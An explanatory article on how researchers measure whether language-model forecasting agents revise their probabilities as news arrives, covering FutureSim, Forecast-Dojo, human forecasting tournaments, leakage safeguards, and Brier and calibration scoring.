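# Do frontier language-model agents update their beliefs as new evidence arrives, and how can it be measured?

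## What it means for an agent to update a forecast

Belief updating means revising an opinion when new evidence comes in. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, typically by asking for a probability, showing some evidence and asking again. Researchers now do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Language models have taken on longer jobs. A model can run as an agent, which works in a loop, using tools such as search and writing notes, until it finishes a task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. One job for such an agent is to follow a question like "Who will be the next prime minister of Nepal?" for three months. On the first day, the agent searches the news and submits a forecast, which is a list of possible answers with a probability for each. As more articles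 appear over the following weeks, it can submit new forecasts. An update is the change from one forecast to a later one on the same question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this way by replaying the news of January to March 2026 to them day by day.

### Why a stated probability stands in for a belief

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers work with the number the forecaster gives. There is a decent argument for this in research on people. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, call forecasts a reasonable proxy for beliefs because their scoring rule gave people the best expected score for reporting the probability they held. Research on models has adopted the same practice. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, define a model's belief update as its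 stated probability after reading a news item minus the one it stated before.

The argument from incentives applies only weakly to models. A tournament forecaster wants to climb the leaderboard, but it is much less clear that the prospect of a good score makes a model state its probabilities carefully. The stated probability could be unconnected to anything the model would go on to do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models for the probability that a patient had a disease, then presenting the same patient in a separate conversation and asking for a decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% probability of disease but orders tests for only one group. If 30% reflects everything the model has picked up about these patients, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the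 tested group, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information across four medical settings, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases, asking for a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a bet at given odds. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict all the answers. They did this for kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, predictions from the hidden number ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models.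 More capable models were also much less likely to put an event at 60% and then turn down a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

A model's forecasts can still contradict one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each acceptable at the forecaster's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions on each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one day). A bettor exploiting the contradictions would have made about 0.2% of the stake on average, and at least 1% on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding cannot account for these contradictions, but they are small. They are a reason to read a stated 43% as "about 43%" and to make little of a one-point change. Yuan and colleagues sensibly ignore changes below a minimum size.

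So the number a strong model states is a usable measure of its belief. The main gap in the evidence is that these experiments used self-contained questions, whereas an agent three weeks into a task has accumulated a long history of searches and notes. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's belief can shift noticeably even while it reasons through a single response, which suggests attributing the belief to a particular run of the model. Two runs that searched for different things may well end up with different forecasts.

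### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the right size for an update if one knows how strong the evidence is. It is easiest to use with odds. Write E for the event and A for the appearance of a certain article:

$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(\text{not } E \mid A)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A \mid \text{not } E)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the article is to appear if the event will happen than if it won't.

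Suppose an agent gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, that a minister will resign this month. An article then reports that the minister has cancelled a foreign trip. Such an article is three times as likely to appear if a resignation is coming than if one is not, so the agent should multiply the odds by three. This gives 3:4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 months like this one, 20 end in a resignation. If the article appears in 12 of those 20 months (60%) and in 16 of the other 80 (20%), then 12 of the 28 months with an article, or about 43%, end in a resignation.

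An agent that moves only from 20% to 25% has under-reacted. It has treated the article as 1.33 times as likely to appear when a resignation is coming as when one is not, but the correct ratio is 3. An agent that jumps from 20% to 80% has over-reacted, because that jump would require a likelihood ratio of 16.

New articles don't always justify changing a forecast. If a second newspaper reprints the first one's story, it adds almost no evidence, and the forecast should stay near 43%. If a second reporter independently finds equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 9:4 and the forecast to 69%. An agent that counts articles without checking where they came from will raise its forecast too much after the reprint. A forecast may also need to change when there is no news. Atanasov and colleagues give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by a set date. With two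 weeks left and Assad still in office, the probability should be very low. Of the questions they studied, 73% had a deadline and ended with the status quo intact, so lowering the probability of change as the deadline approaches is a large part of good updating.

The likelihood ratio of a real article is unknown. In a laboratory experiment with coloured balls drawn from an urn, the experimenter can calculate the correct probability, but Atanasov and colleagues point out that the correct probability for a real election on a given day is unknowable. To judge whether an agent responded too little to a real article, researchers therefore need a substitute for the correct probability, such as the forecast of a human crowd.

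"Does the agent update?" thus hides three separate questions:

- Does the agent change its forecast at all?
- Does the change go in the right direction, and by the right amount?
- Do the agent's forecasts end up more accurate?

The answers can differ. The agent that jumped from 20% to 80% moved in the right direction but much too far, yet it will score better than the agent that moved correctly to 43% if the minister resigns. If the minister stays, the agent that moved correctly will score worse than if it had never seen the article. A single outcome is weak evidence of an update's quality, so tests of accuracy need many questions.

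Models have failed at different stages of updating. In early runs of FutureSim, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, until Goel and colleagues added prompts that encouraged revision. The small open models that Yuan and colleagues tested did revise, often in the right direction, but by much too little.

### What good human forecasters do

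The best evidence on how people update comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities on geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed. The winning research team, the Good Judgment Project, studied how its accurate forecasters differed from the others.

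Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed the first two years, with 743 people and 199 questions. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, which in their version runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Assigning equal probability to every possible answer would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30. The strongest correlate of accuracy they measured was the number of forecasts a person made per question. Its correlation with the Brier score was −0.49, meaning that people who updated more tended to have lower error. The correlations were −0.30 for both time spent deliberating and working in a team, and −0.22 for intelligence.

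The correlation between frequent updating and accuracy needs careful interpretation. Participants averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question, so "frequent" updating often meant making two forecasts instead of one. People who kept updating also made some of their forecasts later, when the outcome was easier to predict. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the correlation disappeared, so any advantage frequent updaters had came from their later forecasts.

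The same project produced the "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) describes how Mellers and colleagues selected the top performers each year and placed them in elite teams. These forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if luck explained their results. Atanasov and colleagues later reported that 175 superforecasters updated more often and in smaller steps than ordinary participants. They made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0, and moved by 11 percentage points at a time, compared with 20. Some of this difference may come from the setting, since superforecasters had also had training and worked with teammates who, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, were unusually likely to share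 relevant news.

Atanasov and colleagues studied forecasters who worked alone, to separate skill from setting. Their sample had 515 forecasters and 481 questions from all four years, and the median question was open for 81 days. They used half of each person's questions to measure how often the person changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They then used these habits to predict the person's accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky streak could not produce both the habits and the accuracy.

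People who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The two mixed groups scored 0.37 and 0.39. Re-entering an old forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

People who took small steps were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. We therefore can't conclude that small steps cause accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made the final forecasts worse by up to 4%. Updates that were 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%, which suggests that people under-reacted slightly.

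Another check gave the opposite impression. It used the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster's next update cannot be predicted from what the forecaster already knows. By that standard, the forecasts moved too much on average. Both findings can be true, because a forecaster can move back and forth for weeks and still end up short of where the evidence pointed. The people who made small updates came closest to the standard.

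There is also some experimental evidence. About half of the participants, chosen at random, took a one-hour course on base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Their accuracy improved, and their updates were 12% smaller than those of the untrained group, although the course contained no general advice to make small updates. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the course's benefit. This estimate is less certain than the benefit itself, because they randomised who took the course, not the size of the updates.

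Goel and colleagues cite this research as a reason to expect a capable agent to update, which seems fair. On questions that stay open for months, relevant evidence keeps arriving, forecasts should respond to it under Bayes' rule, and the people with the best records do respond. But it doesn't follow that an agent should update as often as possible. The typical volunteer revised a forecast once, whereas an agent can revise every day, and even among superforecasters the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The advantage of small revisions may also be specific to slow-moving geopolitical questions. Atanasov and colleagues warn that a different pattern might work better for sports and drug trials, where one result can sharply change the outlook.

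An agent that works for weeks has to deal with its own old notes as well as new information. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their own earlier explanations as established fact and then make overconfident mistakes. If such an agent is also buying stock or planning shipments, it may still be basing decisions in the sixth week on a forecast that was reasonable in the first.

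## Setting up a test in which the news unfolds

To test whether an agent keeps its forecasts current, researchers need questions that the agent cannot answer from memory and news that keeps arriving while the questions are open. They can ask live questions, about events that have not happened yet, and wait. Or they can build a replay, which asks about past events and releases archived news in its original order, so that the events are still in the future for the agent.

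### Live questions or a replay

Nobody yet knows the answers to live questions, so they rule out leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the agent. *ForecastBench* (2025), a benchmark whose questions are constantly renewed, includes only those with no known answer at the time of submission. The research group Epoch AI points out that the outcomes of such questions cannot be in a model's training data.

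They are slow, though, because a question about the next three months takes three months to answer. A researcher also cannot repeat those months to test a newer model, or to see how the same agent would have done without its notes. In a replay, a researcher can run the same three months again with one change, such as cutting off new articles. Forecasting suits this method because a forecast does not change the events. If the agent were running a company, the researcher would have to guess how customers and competitors would have reacted to its decisions. Goel and colleagues give this as a reason for building FutureSim around forecasts.

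A replay's weakness is that the answers already exist and can reach the agent through its training or its searches. Training is a problem if the events fall before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so replays go out of date as models with later cutoffs appear. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on events from March to May 2026. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a stated cutoff of 16 February 2026, so FutureSim, whose questions start resolving on 1 January, would not be a fair test of it. Where a developer had published no cutoff, Ye and colleagues mostly used the model's release date, which is a cautious choice. For the other models, checking that the events came after the cutoff depends on the developer's stated date being accurate.

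For studying updating, being able to rerun a period probably matters more than preventing all leakage. Without reruns, researchers cannot tell whether an agent improved because it read the news or because the questions became easier.

### Why tournaments say little about updating

The best-known live tests compare AI systems with expert human forecasters, and the systems have nearly caught up. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

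Metaculus calculates these points by dividing one team's probability for the actual outcome by the other's, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.26 points is the difference between giving the true answer 60% and giving it 59.8%, while a gap of 20 points is the difference between 60% and 49%.

The Metaculus tournament measures forecasting skill at one moment. Under the spring season's rules, as described in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), each question stayed open to the bots for 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecast that stood at the close. The professionals had three days. A bot that researched each question well would lose no points by never returning to it.

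ForecastBench has the same limitation. Slides by the ForecastBench Team (2025) show that models receive questions at midnight and must answer by the end of the same day. The organisers then wait for the outcomes and ask new questions in later rounds, so a model that scores better in June than in March has answered different questions rather than revised its earlier answers.

In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system can't appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after submission. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them to make the comparison. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of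 the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the point is relevant here because questions that resolve soon leave little time for updating.

A live test could take revisions into account. Metaculus has a score that averages a forecaster's performance over the whole period a question is open, so someone who revises promptly after important news scores higher than someone who revises late. But the score also depends on how good the first forecast was. A forecaster who starts at 80% and stays there can match one who starts at 50% and climbs to 95%. The same ambiguity affects the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August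 2026. That is impressive, but the bot's rank does not show how much of its lead came from updating.

### Why profit is a poor measure of belief

Researchers can also follow an agent over time by giving it money and letting it trade. Goel and colleagues describe two such tests from 2026. In PredictionArena, agents trade live on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and its price serves as a rough probability. In KellyBench, agents build statistical models and bet on Premier League football matches over a long period. Agents in both tests have reasons to react to new information, and their results show whether they can profit from what they know.

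The trouble is that profit depends on the size of the bets as well as on the beliefs behind them. A standard formula, the Kelly criterion, gives the share of one's money to stake for the fastest long-run growth. If the agent believes an event has probability $p$ and the contract costs $q$, with $p$ above $q$, the share is

$$f = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

Suppose an agent correctly believes that each of a series of events has a 60% chance, and every contract costs 50 cents. It should stake 20% of its money each time. If it wins 60 of 100 such bets, it ends with about 7.5 times its starting money. A second agent with the same beliefs that stakes half its money each time would have about 3% left after the same wins and losses. On a profit leaderboard, the second agent would look like a much worse forecaster than the first.

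Trades also leave most beliefs unrecorded. If an agent raises its probability from 40% to 60% after reading an article, and the market price has already made the same move, the agent has no reason to trade, so its trades won't show that it updated well. Asking the agent for its probability is a much simpler way to study updating.

### FutureSim: three months with the agent in charge

In FutureSim, agents do give probabilities. Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles from the first quarter of 2026 and had a language model turn them into questions worded as if the answers were still unknown. Each answer is short and appears in the articles. After several rounds of filtering, they kept 330 questions. About half concern international politics or war, and 23% concern sports. One question is "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?", and the answer is Balendra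 Shah.

The agent starts on 24 December 2025 with a table of all 330 questions, which gives each question's background, rules for deciding the answer and resolution date. It can search the about 7.1 million news articles published up to that day or open the files directly. The full archive has 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, and the remaining roughly quarter of a million are added as the date advances.

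The environment gives the agent only two built-in actions, submitting a forecast on a question and moving to the next day. The agent gets no list of answers to choose from, so it has to propose its own. It can name up to five and give each a probability, with a total of no more than 100%. If someone enters an election race in February, the agent can include them in a forecast that month. A separate language model later judges whether the agent's wording matches the true answer, so "Balen Shah" would be accepted for "Balendra Shah".

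When a question resolves, FutureSim shows the agent the correct answer and its own score, so the agent can learn from earlier results as well as from the news. An agent that discovers in January that it has been overconfident can lower its probabilities on all the questions still open. The replay ends on 28 March, when the last question resolves. In a single run, GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 turns and processed 12.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent depends on summaries and on notes in its files.

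### Forecast-Dojo: the same dates for every model

Ye and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket. They used 230 events that opened and closed between March and May 2026 for evaluation, and 1,338 earlier ones for training. Unlike the questions in FutureSim, these come with a list of possible answers. Of the 230 evaluation events, 40 are yes-or-no questions and 190 have several options. The news archive holds 18.8 million articles.

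The researchers also choose the forecast dates. They leave out the last two days before an event closes, count the remaining days $n$, and set the number of dates to

$$T = \min\left(10, \max\left(3, \text{round}(\sqrt{n})\right)\right)$$

Ye and colleagues scale the number of forecast dates for each event with the square root of its number of eligible days, which keeps a few long-running events from dominating the results. An event with 16 eligible days, for example, gets four dates. They divide the 16 days into four blocks of four and pick one day from each block, favouring days when the market price moved a lot or newspapers published a lot. The 230 events have 797 forecast dates in total, but only 67 events have a fourth date and 25 have a fifth, so most trajectories have three points.

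On each date the agent begins a new session. It can search for articles published up to that day, read them in full and run calculations. It must give a probability for every option. It never sees the market price or learns how an event turned out. Every model goes through the 797 dates four times in each of three settings: without research tools, with tools but no memory, and with tools plus a notebook it wrote on the previous date.

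Without memory, an agent cannot see its earlier forecast or anchor on it, so it answers the same question afresh with more articles available. Comparing its answers across dates shows how much the additional news helps. Only the runs with a notebook can show whether an agent revises its own earlier opinion sensibly.

### Letting the agent choose when to update

Some failures show up only when the agent decides for itself when to revise a forecast. The agents that advanced FutureSim's calendar without revising anything would have looked more diligent in Forecast-Dojo, which requires a new forecast on every date. In real use, an agent has to notice without a reminder that the situation in Nepal has changed, and decide which of several hundred open questions deserve its attention that day. FutureSim tests whether it can do both.

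The agents' choices also depend on their instructions. In an improved harness that Goel and colleagues wrote for FutureSim, the prompt tells agents to update only after finding specific new evidence. This rule is sensible for an agent that might otherwise change its forecast daily without good reason, but it is bad for a question like the one about Assad's fall, where the forecast should change even without news. A low number of updates in this harness could therefore result from following the rule as much as from inattention.

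Letting agents choose which forecasts to revise also makes models hard to compare. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues gave five agents the same starting forecasts so that differences in their first guesses would not matter. Only 46 of the 330 questions were revised by all five agents. Those 46 are unusual, because a development that prompts every agent to revise is likely to be clear. On the remaining questions, an agent's score reflects both which forecasts it chose to revise and how well it revised them, and the two are hard to separate.

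Fixed dates let a researcher compare how much each model's forecast for the same event changed between the same two days. The models will not have read all the same articles, since each does its own searching, but they all had access to the same ones. This makes Forecast-Dojo better suited to measuring how well agents use new information, and FutureSim to measuring whether they look for it. A test could combine the two by letting agents revise whenever they like and also requiring a forecast on certain days.

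### Keeping the future out

A date filter on an ordinary search engine is not enough to prevent leakage, as Goel and colleagues found when they tried the search service Brave. One of their questions was which country the silver medallist in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics would represent. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent searched for favourites and limited the results to pages from 1 to 30 January. Brave returned a page from a fan-written wiki that was dated 9 January, but its preview text gave the result of the race on 8 February, with Emma Aicher of Germany winning silver.

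The page had an old date but new text, presumably because somebody had edited it after the race. An agent that answered "Germany" on 30 January would have looked like an excellent forecaster. Such a leak is worse in a test of updating, because the agent appears to succeed when it searches, finds relevant evidence and moves sharply towards the truth.

Both replays therefore use frozen copies of news pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly saves large parts of the web. Later edits to the live page don't change these copies, but each copy still needs the right date, since a page saved in May may have a publication date in March. Ye and colleagues use the publication or modification date recorded in the page's code, or the date of the copy for the 13% of articles that have neither. If an editor changed the text without changing the recorded date, the article could still appear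 too early. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 check whether any of the 15 most relevant articles for each event revealed its outcome. This should catch the obvious cases, but an agent with 400 tool calls per forecast can read many more than those 15 articles.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the archive to see future news. FutureSim's agents can run commands on a computer, so they could otherwise download a web page or open a folder of future news. Goel and colleagues run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access except to the model itself. The sandbox contains no folders for future dates, and the search tool refuses dates later than the simulated day. The ranking of search results can also reveal later events, since an up-to-date search engine may put an obscure politician at the top because he has since become famous. The model that ranks articles in FutureSim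 finished training in mid-2025, before any of the events.

Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country's measles status, besides that of the United States, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) would review at a meeting on 13 April 2026. PAHO had already named Mexico in an announcement on 16 January. GPT-5.5, given web access, traced the answer back to 11 November 2025. Canada had just lost its measles-free status, and the United States and Mexico were the two remaining countries approaching the limit of 12 months of local transmission.

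If this question had stayed in the test with its April date, an agent could have appeared to improve just by finding the January announcement. Goel and colleagues change each question's date to the earliest one on which public evidence settled the answer, and discard the question if that date falls before 2026. They use language models to find these dates, so some are probably wrong. Ye and colleagues instead stop two days before a market closes, which is simpler but cruder, because a market can stay open for a week after everyone knows the result.

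FutureSim's agents can see when each question resolves, and the improved harness has them begin by checking the questions that resolve the next day. Because the researchers corrected these dates in hindsight, the agents learn when the decisive news is about to arrive, though not what it will be. Real forecasters rarely know this, so FutureSim probably makes its agents look somewhat better at timing their updates than they would be in practice.

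### How the choice of questions shapes the results

Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025, because they were too easy. They also removed questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the answer marked correct might be wrong. Both decisions are reasonable, but the remaining questions are hard to answer before the news arrives and easy after it, which leaves agents a lot of room to improve. Accuracy on them therefore cannot be compared with accuracy on a test of ordinary questions.

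Some of the questions may be too hard to reveal much. Goel and colleagues found that, in the final forecasts from the improved harness, none of the four best models ranked the right answer first on 229 of the 330 questions. All four got another 33 right, so the differences in accuracy between them come from the remaining 68. The filtering may also favour GPT-5.5, the best performer in the test, because it was one of the models used to filter the questions, and those it tends to misread were less likely to be kept.

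Because the questions are written from news articles, they also tend to be about cases where something newsworthy happened. The wording of the Nepal question, for example, implies that somebody will be sworn in. Expecting the status quo was usually right in the human tournament described earlier, but it can lower an agent's score in FutureSim. DeepSeek V4 Pro often included answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it.

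Forecast-Dojo uses hindsight more directly to select events. Ye and colleagues keep an event if its market price moved by at least 50 percentage points in total or showed a clear trend towards the true outcome. They measure the trend by subtracting the price movements away from the true outcome from the movements towards it, then dividing by the total movement. The result ranges from −1 for a market that only moved away from the truth to 1 for one that only moved towards it, and a score of at least 0.2 counts as a clear trend. So a market in which the true outcome rose steadily from 45% to 60% is kept, whereas one in which it fell steadily from 60% to 45% is dropped.

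This tilts the sample towards events in which the news pointed to the correct outcome, and anyone following the news will seem to improve more on such events. The effect is probably modest, because this stage removed only 45 of 423 events, and some of those were removed instead because the market had been nearly certain of the outcome all along. A later stage removed 148 of the remaining 378. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast, and Ye and colleagues kept only the events that passed both this check and the check for leaks. Forecast-Dojo's results therefore apply to questions with informative press coverage. They are likely to overstate how much an agent would gain from reading the news about a poorly covered question.

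The forecast dates are not typical days either. They are chosen with a 70% weight on market movement and 30% on the worldwide volume of news, so many fall on days when something important had just happened. This makes it easier to see, with only three or four forecasts per event, whether agents respond to major developments. But much of following a question for months is reading minor stories and leaving the forecast almost unchanged, and these dates give agents few opportunities to overreact to such stories.

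## Scoring a series of forecasts on the same question

An agent that follows a question for weeks makes a series of forecasts. The simplest way to score them is top-1 accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer the agent gives the highest probability is correct. Accuracy is easy to understand, but most updates don't change it. Suppose an agent gives Balendra Shah a 34% chance of becoming Nepal's prime minister, ahead of every other candidate, and raises this to 90% as the results come in. If he wins the post, its accuracy is 100% on both days. Another agent moves from 49% to 51% on a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, and its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%.

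Accuracy also doesn't reward an agent for choosing its probabilities carefully, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using accuracy as the main measure on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy can rank models differently from a score that uses the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave models research tools but no notebook, GPT-5.5 was right slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (57.7% against 56.4%), but GPT-5.6 Sol had the better Brier score.

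### The Brier score and FutureSim's version of it

The Brier score uses every probability in the forecast. If $p_c$ is the probability given to option $c$, and $y$ is the option that turned out to be right, the score is

$$B = \sum_c \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\right)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ equals 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast with all its probability on one wrong option scores 2. Spreading the probability evenly over $K$ options scores $1 - 1/K$. For yes-or-no questions, some researchers count only the error on "yes", which halves the score, so a 50% forecast can be worth 0.25 in one paper and 0.5 in another. Ye and colleagues use the version that runs from 0 to 2.

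In FutureSim, the right answer may not be among those the agent proposes. Goel and colleagues therefore add up the squared errors over the answers the agent named plus the right answer, which gets a probability of 0 if the agent left it out. They subtract the total from 1 and call the result the Brier skill score:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \sum_{o \,\in\, \text{named} \,\cup\, \{y\}} \left(p_o - \mathbf{1}[o = y]\right)^2$$

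Higher scores are now better. A forecast with all its probability on the correct answer scores 1, a forecast with no answer scores 0, and a forecast with all its probability on one wrong answer scores −1.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. Suppose one agent gives the Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10:

$$1 - (0.55 - 1)^2 - 0.25^2 - 0.10^2 = 0.725$$

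A second agent gives the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, the Seahawks 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10:

$$1 - 0.55^2 - 0.20^2 - (0.15 - 1)^2 - 0.10^2 = -0.075$$

The second agent did list the winner, but it would have scored better by submitting nothing.

Spreading probability evenly over $K$ listed options would score $1/K$ on FutureSim's scale, so a score of 0 does not correspond to random guessing. Across Forecast-Dojo's events, this even spread would average about 0.23. FutureSim doesn't list the options, so its agents can easily score below 0. Equally good forecasters could therefore get a negative score in FutureSim and a positive one in Forecast-Dojo.

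### Why honest probabilities score best

A badly chosen score can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72, while one who answers 5% averages 0.80. A score is called proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe.

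A few lines of algebra show that the Brier skill score is proper. If the named answer $i$ is right, multiplying out the squares gives a score of $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$. If none of the named answers is right, the score is $-\sum_j p_j^2$. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the agent really believes answer $i$ has. The score it should expect is then

$$2\sum_i \pi_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2 = \sum_i \pi_i^2 - \sum_i (p_i - \pi_i)^2$$

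The agent's report affects only the last term, which is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $\pi_i$. An agent that believes an answer is 60% likely but reports 90% scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ worse on average.

The probabilities in a forecast don't have to add up to 100%. In a sample forecast published by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave five candidates for prime minister of Nepal 34%, 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%, and left the other 23% unassigned. It gave the 34% to Shah, who won, so the forecast scores 0.51. Assigning the other 23% to "someone else" would have lowered the score by 0.05 with no chance of raising it, because no grader would accept "someone else" as the winner's name.

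The proof assumes that the answer key is right. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions resolved with an AI search engine. If 3% of the answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong at random, an agent that was certain of the outcome would score best on average by forecasting 97%. This hardly matters for most forecasts, but it matters for an agent that has correctly moved to 99.9%.

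### Giving credit for updating early

A time-weighted score rewards early updates by averaging over the days a question is open. If $T$ is the set of those days, the score for one question is

$$\text{TW} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \text{BSS}_t$$

A forecast stays in effect until the agent replaces it, and days before the first forecast count as 0. Goel and colleagues add up the results for all questions and multiply the total by 100.

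Take a question that is open for ten days. An agent names only the right answer, first with a probability of 0.3, which scores 0.51, and later with 0.8, which scores 0.96. If it updates after day 5, it averages

$$\frac{5 \times 0.51 + 5 \times 0.96}{10} = 0.735$$

If it updates after day 9, it averages 0.555. The last forecast is the same in both cases.

An agent that forecast 0.485 on the first day and never updated would also average 0.735. To separate good updating from a good first guess, one can take an agent's average score and subtract what it would have scored by keeping its first forecast. By this measure, the agent that updated after day 5 gained 0.225, the one that updated after day 9 gained 0.045, and the one that never updated gained nothing.

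Time-weighting can also stop a score from being proper, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved for the rule used on the platform Good Judgment Open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves no. The platform averages the score over the days until resolution. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Early forecasts therefore count far more when the answer is yes, and a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting

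$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 2/52} \approx 74\%$$

Metaculus avoids the problem by always averaging scores up to the scheduled closing date and counting each day after an early resolution as zero. The first two weeks then have the same weight whatever happens, so 10% is again the best forecast to report. FutureSim's agents have no such reason to exaggerate, because they know the resolution dates in advance and therefore how much each day counts. A live test with questions like "Will this happen by 31 December?" would need Metaculus's correction.

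FutureSim prompts agents to maximise their score over time, but its published curves show the quality of the forecasts in place on each day. This mismatch is fairly harmless because reporting honest probabilities is the best strategy under both measures. The curves also show when an agent improved, which a single average would hide.

### Measuring calibration along the trajectory

A forecaster is well calibrated if things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To track calibration over a series of forecasts, researchers can group the forecasts by days left to resolution and, within each group, compare the stated probabilities with how often the answers were right.

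Pooling forecasts from all dates can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an agent gives its top answer 70% on every question, both a month ahead and a day ahead, and is right 55% of the time a month ahead and 85% a day ahead. When pooled, its 70% forecasts are right 70% of the time, so its calibration looks perfect, although it was overconfident early and underconfident late. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that predict numerical series. It measures calibration separately at each distance into the future and reports both the average error and the worst.

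The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into bins by the probability of the top answer, takes the gap between stated and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many forecasts each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \left|\bar{p}_k - \bar{y}_k\right|$$

$n_k$ is the number of forecasts in bin $k$, $n$ is the total number, $\bar{p}_k$ is the average stated probability in the bin, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share that were right. If 60 forecasts average 70% and 50% are right, while the other 40 average 40% and 35% are right, the error is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

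*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that small samples make the standard estimate of binned calibration error too high, even when the true error is zero. Chance creates gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, and taking absolute values stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 20 forecasts of 70%, the average gap is about 8 percentage points. With 200 forecasts, it is about 2.6 points. FutureSim has 330 questions, so splitting them into four periods and ten bins would leave about eight forecasts per bin.

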